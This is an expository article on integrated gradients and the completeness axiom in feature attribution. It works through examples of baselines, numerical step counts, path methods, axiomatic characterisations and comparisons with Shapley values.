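# The completeness axiom in feature attribution and the problem of a fixed baseline under noise

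## Attributions, baselines and how integrated gradients are computed

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its share of that output. Many common methods satisfy completeness, which requires the shares to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input, called the baseline. The baseline is usually one fixed vector, such as a black image or a row of zeros. But real inputs are noisy, and so are baselines estimated from data, so shares that add up exactly for one baseline may change when someone measures that baseline again. One response is to use randomised baselines, which replace the single vector with draws from a distribution.

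Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number. Networks usually return many numbers, such as an image classifier's score for each class, so whoever wants an explanation picks one. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines f as the raw score of the chosen class (the logit), before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines f as a function with values between 0 and 1, like a probability. Either choice works, but a study has to state which it uses because the attributions divide up a different quantity in each case.

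An attribution is a vector with one number per feature. A positive number means that the feature raised the output relative to the baseline, and a negative number means that the feature lowered it. The baseline, written x', is an input of the same length as x that is meant to represent the absence of signal. Choosing a good baseline is a separate problem. Sundararajan and colleagues used the black image for object recognition and all-zero word vectors for text.

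### Why the slope at the input is not enough

The gradient of f at a point is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and every other feature is held fixed. In a linear model, these derivatives are the coefficients, and multiplying each coefficient by its feature value gives a fair account of what each feature contributed. Practitioners often inspect these products for linear models, but the same calculation fails for a network when the function is nonlinear.

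Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example. ReLU(z), the most common building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2.

This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The output therefore rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, x = 2, and because there is only one feature, it must account for the whole increase. But the function is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, and any attribution proportional to the gradient is also 0.

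The outputs of large networks flatten in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, on a series of pictures that runs from a black image to a photograph. The score for the correct class climbs early and then hardly changes, so the slopes at the full photograph are little help in identifying which pixels raised the score.

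### The integrated gradients formula

Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over the whole straight line from baseline to input. A number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on the line: the point x' + α(x − x') is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα.

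The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from the baseline to the input. A feature with the same value in both therefore gets an attribution of zero, whatever its slope.

In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

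Completeness, for IG, is the equation

IG₁ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x').

Completeness holds because adding the products of slope and distance over all features gives the slope of f along the line, and integrating that slope along the line gives the total change in f. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that f be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere, a condition that networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet.

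A second example has two features, so there is something to divide. It comes from Sarpong and Commey:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0).

The line from baseline to input consists of the points (α, α), with α running from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line and averages 1/2. Feature 1 changes by 1, so its attribution is 1/2. By symmetry, feature 2 also gets 1/2. The attributions sum to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Neither feature can raise the output while the other is zero, and IG splits their joint effect evenly.

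The gradient at the input does badly here too, this time by making the total too large. At (1, 1), both slopes are 1. Multiplying each slope by its feature value, a popular shortcut called gradient × input, gives attributions of (1, 1), which add up to 2, but the output is 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that this shortcut is IG with a zero baseline and a single step.

### From the integral to a sum

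For a real network nobody can write the integral down in closed form, so programs replace it with a sum:

1. Choose the output f, the input x and the baseline x', and pick a number of steps m.
2. Place m points on the straight line from x' to x. Sundararajan and colleagues put them at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, the right-hand end of each of m equal intervals.
3. Compute the gradient of f at every point and average the m gradients, feature by feature.
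4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.
5. Add up the results and compare the total with f(x) − f(x'). The amount by which they differ is the completeness gap. If it is too large, raise m and start again from step 2.

Each point costs one run of the model forwards and one backwards, which is why people care about m at all.

The ReLU example is small enough to do by hand, but it needs a convention for the slope at x = 1, where the slope jumps from 1 to 0 and has no single value. Any value between 0 and 1 is legitimate for a ReLU at its kink, and software has to pick one. In theory the choice hardly matters, but *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) found that at ordinary 32-bit precision it changed the computed gradients considerably about half of the time. The sums below use 0, which did best in the paper's training runs with plain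 stochastic gradient descent.

With ten steps, the right-hand points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2. The slope is 1 at the first four points. The fifth is at the kink, where the slope is counted as 0, and the slope is also 0 at the remaining five. The average slope is therefore 0.4, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.8, where the true answer is 1. With 100 steps, 49 points have slope 1 and the result is 0.98. Midpoints are more accurate here. With ten steps they are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on, and the slope is 1 at five of them and 0 at the rest, so the result is exactly 1.

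That success is partly luck. With eleven steps, the middle midpoint falls on the kink, and the result drops to 0.91. The table gives the total attribution for both examples, and the exact value is 1 in every column.

| Steps m | ReLU example, right-hand points | ReLU example, midpoints | x₁x₂, right-hand points | x₁x₂, midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
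| 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.025 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

For the product x₁x₂, the midpoint rule is exact at any m, because the slope grows at a constant rate along the line and each midpoint value equals the average over its interval. When the slope varies smoothly, the rule's error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this pattern for a simulation whose exact attributions are known. The relative error fell from 0.004 with 5 points to about 0.000001 with 300. This rate is not guaranteed for functions with kinks, and ReLU networks have many.

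Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced points and unequal weights, integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly with m points. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property by building a graph network (a network that works on nodes and their connections) entirely out of polynomial operations. For the paper's four-block model, eight points reduced the completeness gap to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. This exactness depends on the polynomial architecture and is not guaranteed for an ordinary network with ReLUs. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, still uses Gauss–Legendre by default, with 50 steps, and offers the left, right, midpoint and trapezoid rules as alternatives.

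### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues originally advised using 20 to 300 steps, which they found enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of f(x) − f(x'). They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a machine translation network, and explained the higher number by the network's nonlinearity. In the ReLU example, the right-hand rule comes within 5% at 40 steps.

The number of steps used has stayed in roughly the same range since then. Google Cloud's documentation suggests starting at 50 and increasing until the sum of the attributions is close enough to the value completeness requires. *LIG* (2026), a study of the language model BERT, typically uses 32 right-hand points, and the article on Inception V4 used 500.

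None of these numbers is safe to copy from one model to another. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap on about 40,000 photographs that the image network InceptionV3 classified correctly. As a fraction of f(x) − f(x'), it was 0.708 with 16 steps, 0.374 with 32, 0.166 with 64 and 0.066 with 128. Even 128 steps, well inside the recommended range, missed the 5% mark on average, and a count near the bottom of the range missed it by much more. Most of the error came from a short stretch of the line, at around a tenth of full brightness, where the network first recognises the picture and the slopes change fast. Repositioning the same 16 points along the line cut the error from 0.708 to 0.404.

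At the other extreme, *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather-forecasting networks, uses four steps by default. On the 50 predictions where its test model was furthest off, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the output difference, though some cases exceeded the 5% limit. So few steps probably suffice partly because the model has a direct connection from the previous state of the atmosphere to the next one, and a function that mostly copies its input is close to linear. *GNN-VIEW* suggests eight steps for users with a graphics processor.

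The 5% threshold is a convention, and it is unreliable when f(x) and f(x') are nearly equal, because a tiny absolute error is then a large percentage of their difference. The Inception V4 article proposes, as a rule of thumb, comparing the error with the size of the output instead.

### What a large gap means, and a small one

For a continuous model, the exact integral has no completeness gap, whatever the baseline and however poorly the network is trained. A large gap in such a model therefore comes from the computation. Feng and colleagues prove that, for the usual sums, the gap equals the numerical integration error added over the features. More steps should shrink it. If they do not, the likely cause is a programming mistake, such as evaluating f(x') under different settings from the rest of the line, or a sudden jump in the model's output, which gradients do not capture.

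A small gap is weaker evidence, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, if f = x₁² − x₂², the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Ten right-hand steps give 1.1 and −1.1. Both are 10% too large in magnitude, but they add up to 0, which equals f(x) − f(x'), so the gap is zero. A single step gives 2 and −2, and the gap is still zero.

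Errors can also partly cancel in ordinary use. Captum's guide *Integrated Gradients* includes a toy model, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), with input (5, 2) and a zero baseline. With 100 steps, the method returns attributions of 3.3428 and −1.3371, with a gap of 0.0057. The exact attributions, which are easy to find by hand, are 10/3 and −4/3, because the output starts to rise a third of the way along the line. The first attribution is off by 0.0095 and the second by 0.0038 in the other direction, so the gap is smaller than the larger error. Swain and Singhi note that, in general, the gap is only a lower bound on the total error. They still find it a useful proxy because, they reasonably argue, the errors in very wrong attributions will rarely cancel completely.

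A better test is to double the number of steps and check whether each attribution changes. *GNN-VIEW* does this by correlating the attributions at m steps with those at 2m. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026), which applies path attributions to models of how cells respond to perturbation, uses a stricter test. It compares 16 points with 32, then increases to 64 or 128 if any array of attributions still changes by more than about 0.1%. It also checks the sum of the attributions.

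Doubling catches errors that cancel in the total, but only if one compares the attribution values and not just the order of the features. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the words of the prompt, estimating the integral by random sampling. On four constructed test cases, the ranking of the words barely changed with more samples (a median rank correlation of 0.995), while the median gap was 0.065 against a tolerance of 0.01. With a baseline of zero vectors, the ranking was almost as stable, but the gap was 0.64. Gaps like these may be acceptable for identifying the top few words, but not for reporting each word's share as a number.

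For some estimators, the gap is always zero. *IG-Lens* (2026), a method for dividing a transformer's output among its layers, credits each step with the change in output observed across that step. These changes add up to the full difference in output with any number of steps, even one, so the gap doesn't indicate how fine the steps were.

Convergence shows only that the program has computed the integral for this f, x and x', and the integral may still be a poor guide. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes such a case in language models, where the line near an all-zero baseline passes through inputs unlike anything in the training data. The gradients there are large, so they dominate the average and give too much weight to words early in the text. Using more steps would not correct this, because it would only approximate the same integral more closely.

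Achara and colleagues encountered a simpler version of this problem. To measure how a test result in a medical prompt affected the model's uncertainty, they used the same prompt without the result as the baseline. They had to realign and pad this shorter prompt to match the length of the original. In one case, adding the result lowered the uncertainty by 0.479 when both prompts were processed normally, but raised it by 0.003 when measured from the realigned baseline. The attributions summed to the second figure with an error of about 0.00001, so they accurately accounted for the wrong difference. Running the model on both versions of the baseline revealed the problem, and this check doesn't require any attributions.

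## Deciding what the attributions must add up to

The attributions in the previous section had to add up to f(x) − f(x'). This requirement is older than neural networks, and researchers in several fields arrived at it separately before it became an axiom for explaining neural networks.

Completeness is appealing partly because it is easy to check on a single prediction, even though nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues considered tests such as altering the top-ranked pixels and watching the score fall, but the score may fall only because the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. They could not think of an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test picture, so they turned to axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom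 and Razaviyayn, 2025) points out that completeness also gives the size of each attribution a meaning, so an attribution of 0.3 means that the feature contributed 0.3 to the change in output.

### One requirement in five versions

The oldest version comes from economics. Several participants demand x₁, …, xₙ units of a service, meeting all the demands costs F(x), and someone has to divide the bill. The shares must add up to F(x). The reference is the case of no demand, which costs nothing, so there is nothing to subtract. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1974. Participant i pays for each unit at the average marginal cost, with the average taken as all demands grow in proportion from zero to x:

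aᵢ = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (tx) dt.

This is the IG formula with a zero baseline. From 1982 onwards, economists proved a series of theorems showing that this is the only method with certain properties, and machine learning researchers later borrowed from their work.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came from image recognition. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output f(x) and pass it backwards through the network as "relevance". In the basic rule, each neuron hands its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them fed in. The total stays the same in every layer:

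f(x) = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels.

Relevance here measures the departure from an undecided state, f = 0, which is the classifier's threshold. For a classifier that returns probabilities, Bach and colleagues first subtract 0.5 from the output so that the threshold is also zero.

DeepLIFT, introduced in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), makes the reference explicit by also running the network on a reference input r. It then explains the difference in each neuron's activation between the two inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses the name summation-to-delta for DeepLIFT's rule that the contributions to a neuron add up to its activation minus its reference activation. At the output, they add up to f(x) − f(r). DeepLIFT avoids the problem of flat slopes because a contribution can be non-zero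 where the gradient is zero.

SHAP, the method of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition. Its version is local accuracy, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates in the original form:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant φ₀ is the reference, the output that remains when every feature is absent. In *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) it is the overall expected prediction. DeepLIFT fits the same equation with φ₀ = f(r). A later SHAP paper, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), describes local accuracy as the attributions adding up to the model's output, which is correct only if φ₀ counts as one of them.

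| Method | What the shares add up to | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley cost sharing | F(x) | no demand, at a cost of 0 |
| LRP | f(x) | an undecided classifier, f = 0 |
| DeepLIFT | f(x) − f(r) | a reference input r |
| SHAP | f(x) − φ₀ | usually the expected prediction |
| IG | f(x) − f(x') | a baseline x' |

Sundararajan and colleagues credit work on DeepLIFT and LRP with identifying completeness as desirable. They also recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to approximately the output itself.

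### How little the equation fixes

Completeness is a single equation with one unknown for every feature. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, someone could choose 9,999 attributions at random and set the last one to make the total equal f(x) − f(x'). Giving every pixel the same share, (f(x) − f(x'))/10,000, also satisfies completeness but does not show which pixels influenced the output.

Bach and colleagues warn that a decomposition can add up to the output without being unique or meaningful. They give a rule that conserves the total but always gives every feature the same sign as the output. For f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and their rule divides it in proportion to the sizes of the two terms, 3 and 2, ignoring their signs. Feature 1 gets 0.6 and feature 2 gets 0.4, although feature 2 lowered the output by 2.

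Serious methods can also disagree while their totals are right. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), the toy model from Captum's guide

The two networks return the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT and LRP both give (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. Each pair adds up to 1, the correct difference, but the shares depend on how the function is implemented. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because gradients depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and treat it as a basic axiom.

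### Why every path gives the right total

The straight line is only one route from x' to x. A path method integrates the gradient along any chosen route. If γ(t) is the position at time t, with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x, the attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × dγᵢ/dt dt.

This is the slope for feature i times the speed at which feature i changes, added up over the whole path. On a straight path at constant speed, that speed is xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and the formula becomes IG.

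To prove completeness, add the attributions and put the sum inside the integral:

A₁ + … + Aₙ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x₁ × dγ₁/dt + … + ∂f/∂xₙ × dγₙ/dt) dt.

By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which f(γ(t)) changes with t. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a rate of change gives the total change:

A₁ + … + Aₙ = f(γ(1)) − f(γ(0)) = f(x) − f(x').

The total attribution depends only on the two ends of the path, but its division among the features depends on the route. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with the product x₁x₂ for paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Feature 1's attribution is the area under the path in the unit square and feature 2's is the area above it, so the two always add up to 1. The straight line gives 1/2 each, the curve x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 and 2/3, and a path that raises feature 1 to its final value before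 changing feature 2 gives 0 and 1.

The proof needs some smoothness. Lerma and Lucas show that the condition in the 2017 paper, a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere, is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 where completeness requires 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path itself.

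ReLU networks are Lipschitz, but a path can run along a kink. For max(x₁, x₂), every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has x₁ = x₂, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so IG does not exist either. Software still returns numbers, but they can depend on how the function is coded. A program that computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, with a ReLU slope of 0 at the kink, gives (0, 1). Writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0) instead, and the completeness gap is zero in both cases.

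### A lone differing feature

If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs differ too, that feature must be responsible. Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom that this feature gets non-zero credit. The plain gradient breaks this axiom in the ReLU example. IG satisfies it because, by completeness, its attributions sum to f(x) − f(x'). Every other feature has xᵢ − x'ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, so the feature that differs gets the whole non-zero sum.

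The 2017 paper presents this as a consequence of completeness in general. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that the argument also needs the unchanged features to receive zero attribution. That condition holds for monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, but not for every complete method.

A path that takes a detour can satisfy completeness and still credit the wrong feature. The function f = x₁(1 − x₂) rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 0), and only feature 1 differs between the two points. Suppose the path raises feature 2 to 1, then raises feature 1 to 1, and finally returns feature 2 to 0. While feature 1 changes, x₂ is 1 and the output stays at 0, so feature 1 gets no credit. The output rises only on the last stretch, so feature 2 gets all the credit even though it has the same value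 in the baseline and the input. The attributions (0, 1) still add up to the change in output.

### From many complete methods to one

Attributions along every path satisfy completeness, so other axioms have to narrow the choice of path. Two axioms account for much of the narrowing. The dummy property requires zero attribution for any feature that doesn't affect the model's output. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of their attributions.

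In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy property exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The theorem includes averages because averaging path methods preserves all three properties. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the result to neural networks, stating that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy these axioms and implementation invariance.

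The theorem does not carry over easily to neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues note that Friedman assumes costs that never fall when demand rises and shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative attributions have to be possible, and then paths that double back satisfy the axioms too. For the product x₁x₂, one such path goes once anticlockwise round the unit square from (0, 0), then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). It gives feature 1 an attribution of −1 and feature 2 an attribution of 2, which add up to 1 as completeness requires. But the product never falls inside the square when either feature rises, so no average of monotone paths could give feature 1 a negative share.

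Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy all the axioms are then, once again, the averages of monotone paths. The proof adds to f a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear part, which linearity permits. For ReLU networks, the result holds wherever the attributions exist and the paths do not run along kinks.

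The 2017 paper uses symmetry to choose the straight-line path. If swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal attributions. Two such features start and end the path with equal values, but one may lag behind the other on some stretch in between. A model can then behave like a product of the two features on that stretch and be flat everywhere else. The slope for each feature on that stretch is the other's value, so the feature that lags gets a larger attribution. This breaks symmetry, and the paper concludes that IG is the only path method that preserves it.

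Lerma and Lucas found the gap in this argument: symmetry restricts the path only when the two features start level and finish level, and elsewhere the path can bend freely. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a compact example for two features between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²).

This path is straight if both features move by the same amount. For the product x₁x₂ with a zero baseline and input (1, 1/2), it curves and gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, whereas IG gives 0.25 to each feature. Both pairs add up to 1/2. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the original claim while proposing a curved path.

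Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Units can then be chosen so that every feature that differs between x' and x starts at 0 and ends at 1. Because these features are equal at both endpoints, symmetry forces them to stay equal along the whole path. In the original units, this path is the straight line from x' to x. IG is therefore the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

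They also prove three characterisations that do not begin with paths:

- Completeness, linearity and the dummy property single out IG when combined with symmetric monotonicity. This axiom compares attributions per unit of change: if one model is nowhere steeper in feature i than another model is in feature j, feature i may not get more per unit. For networks with kinks, the axiom needs a version that does not rely on derivatives.
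- Completeness, linearity, positivity and scale invariance single out IG when combined with proportionality. If the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each attribution must be proportional to the feature's value. The authors admit that this suits people pooling money better than it suits most model inputs.
- For smooth (analytic) models, it is enough to fix the attributions for products of powers, dividing the credit in proportion to the exponents, and to require that the attributions of ever better polynomial approximations converge to those of the model.

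### Two complete methods that disagree

The Shapley value is also an average over monotone paths. Each path switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, and the average runs over every possible order. It therefore has completeness, linearity, the dummy property and positivity, and it preserves symmetry as well. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that it can still disagree with IG. Take

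f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3).

The straight line consists of the points (α, 3α). Feature 1 is smaller along the whole line, so the slope is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, and IG gives (1, 0).

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be raised. If feature 1 is raised to 1 first, the minimum stays at 0, and raising feature 2 then lifts it to 1, so feature 2 gets the full attribution of 1. In the other order, feature 1 gets the full attribution. The average is (1/2, 1/2).

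Both answers add up to 1, and both are defensible. Feature 1 limits the output as the two features grow in proportion, but neither feature can raise the output while the other is at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. The two methods also react differently to small changes in the input. When the input changes from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99), IG moves from (1, 0) to (0, 0.99), while the Shapley value moves only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495).

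In other cases, IG gives the more natural answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with a zero baseline and input (2, 2). The Shapley value splits the output of 2¹⁰¹ equally between the two features. IG gives feature 1 a share of 100/101, since x₁ makes up 100 of the 101 factors in the product.

Sundararajan and colleagues also have practical objections to the Shapley value. The pixels in a 10,000-pixel picture can be ordered in 10,000! ways, and following even one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. These runs use mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

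SHAP also has a uniqueness theorem. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* states that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with local accuracy, missingness (an absent feature gets zero attribution) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, its attribution does not fall). Completeness, here called local accuracy, is also an axiom in the theorems that single out IG. These results are compatible because the other axioms differ.

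SHAP's theorem also assumes that someone has already chosen what the model returns when features are absent. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods. One option is to replace absent features with reference values, and another is to average the output over data that match the features present. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, because no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

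### Why the baseline cannot be dropped

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves in an appendix that no method with the dummy property, which gives zero to any feature the model ignores, can make its attributions add up to f(x) itself for every model. A model that returns 5 for every input ignores all its features, so the attributions are all zero and can't add up to 5. They can add up to the difference from a baseline, f(x) − f(x'), because here that is 5 − 5 = 0.

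A method that appears to divide up the whole output must either keep a reference or give credit to features that the model ignores. SHAP keeps the reference as the constant φ₀. For a linear classifier with V inputs and a constant term b, Bach and colleagues add b/V to the relevance of every input, so each input would get b/V even if all the weights were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline x' where the model's output is near zero. This makes f(x') small enough to ignore, but the attributions still depend on which baseline is chosen.

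Taimeskhanov and Garreau go further and argue that the usual axioms are "overly restrictive". For a model that depends on a single feature, completeness and the dummy property give that feature the whole change in output and the others zero. With linearity added, the axioms also determine the attributions for every linear model. A smooth model is a linear function plus a remainder, so its attributions are the gradient at some chosen point, multiplied by x − x', plus the attributions of the remainder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the remainder matters little if the model has little curvature. In that case, any method that satisfies these axioms and one continuity condition gives nearly the same result as gradient × input, and may share its faults, such as tending to act as an edge detector.

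They also find that natural changes to the axioms lead to contradictions. One change would give zero to any feature that does not affect the model's output near the input. In the ReLU example the function is flat around x = 2, so the only feature would get 0, but completeness requires 1. Another change would give interchangeable features equal credit even when their values differ. Consider a model that counts how many of its two features are at least zero, with both negative at the baseline. The count rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input (1, −1). Linearity, completeness and the dummy property give (1, 0), but the stronger symmetry axiom requires (1/2, 1/2).

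The contradictions are sound, but they are evidence against the modified axioms, not against completeness with a baseline. The comparison with gradient × input is less convincing for networks with kinks. At x = 2 in the ReLU example, gradient × input gives 0, while every complete method gives 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but a tighter bend has more curvature, which increases their bound.

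IG also fails their continuity condition, which requires models with nearly equal outputs to get nearly equal attributions. The function sin(k²(x₁ − x₂))/k never exceeds 1/k in size, so it approaches zero as k grows. Yet for input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, IG attributes k to feature 1 and −k to feature 2. A link between low curvature and gradient × input needs a separate proof for IG.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau's alternative keeps only linearity from the usual axioms. It starts with attributions for the simplest models, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and builds other models as sums of these. In one version, for two inputs between 0 and 1, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other takes every value equally often. This needs no baseline, but the attributions no longer add up to a meaningful quantity. For the model f = x₁ at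 (1, 1), feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 1/2, although the model ignores feature 2. The attributions add up to 3/2, while the output is 1.

### When the total matters

Completeness matters most when someone uses the output as an amount. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features. If a customer's premium is 620 and the reference customer's is 500, an itemised explanation has to account for exactly 120. The same applies when a bank or hospital wants to break a risk score down into points. For a chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages are meaningful only if the attributions have a known total.

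The explained output must then be in the same units as the bill. Many pricing models predict the logarithm of a price. Complete attributions for such a model add up to a difference in logarithms, so each attribution corresponds to a factor that multiplies the price, not an amount added to it.

The total doesn't matter for a ranking, because multiplying every attribution by the same positive number changes the total but not the order. Such rescaling can also make attributions complete. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), gradient × input gives (1, 1), and halving both numbers makes them complete. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the ranking is right. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for complete and linear methods, a large share does not guarantee that the output would respond to a change in that feature.

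Many uses of attribution need only the ranking of features. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, to find the words that triggered each type. Phrases such as "how many" indicated a numerical answer, as expected, but the name "charles" was a trigger for yes/no questions. Seeing the word near the top of the list was enough to notice that mistake.

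## Choosing a single baseline, and what each choice hides

In the cost-sharing problem, the reference is easy to find because a participant who wants no service demands zero units. But a network needs a number in every input position, so someone has to pick a value to represent an absent feature. Researchers call this the problem of missingness, and each baseline is one way to handle it.

### What the original paper asked for

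Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame. To judge whether something caused an outcome, people imagine what would have happened without it, and the baseline stands for that imagined case.

A good baseline needs more than the near-zero output that the paper recommends. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If this adversarial image were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, some of the attributions would reflect the microscope. The paper therefore also recommends a baseline with no signal, so that any pattern in the attributions comes from the input.

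For object recognition, a black image and an image of random noise both meet these conditions, although the black image may show edges more cleanly. For text, the baseline can be the all-zero word vector. It is not a valid input, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so in the limit, a word with no importance would have the zero vector.

Many baselines satisfy these conditions. The table gives the exact IG attributions for four baselines, again using the product x₁x₂ with input (1, 1).

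| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The output is exactly zero at all four baselines. Every row also satisfies completeness, as it would with any baseline, so neither condition can show that (0, 0) is a better reference than (0, 5).

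### A feature at its baseline value gets no credit

The main fault of a single baseline is that IG gives zero attribution to any feature with the same value in the baseline and the input, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Such a feature never changes along the line, so IG doesn't measure the effect of changing it. In the second row of the table, feature 1 is 1 in both the baseline and the input and gets zero attribution, although setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A feature close to its baseline value gets a small attribution unless its slope is very large.

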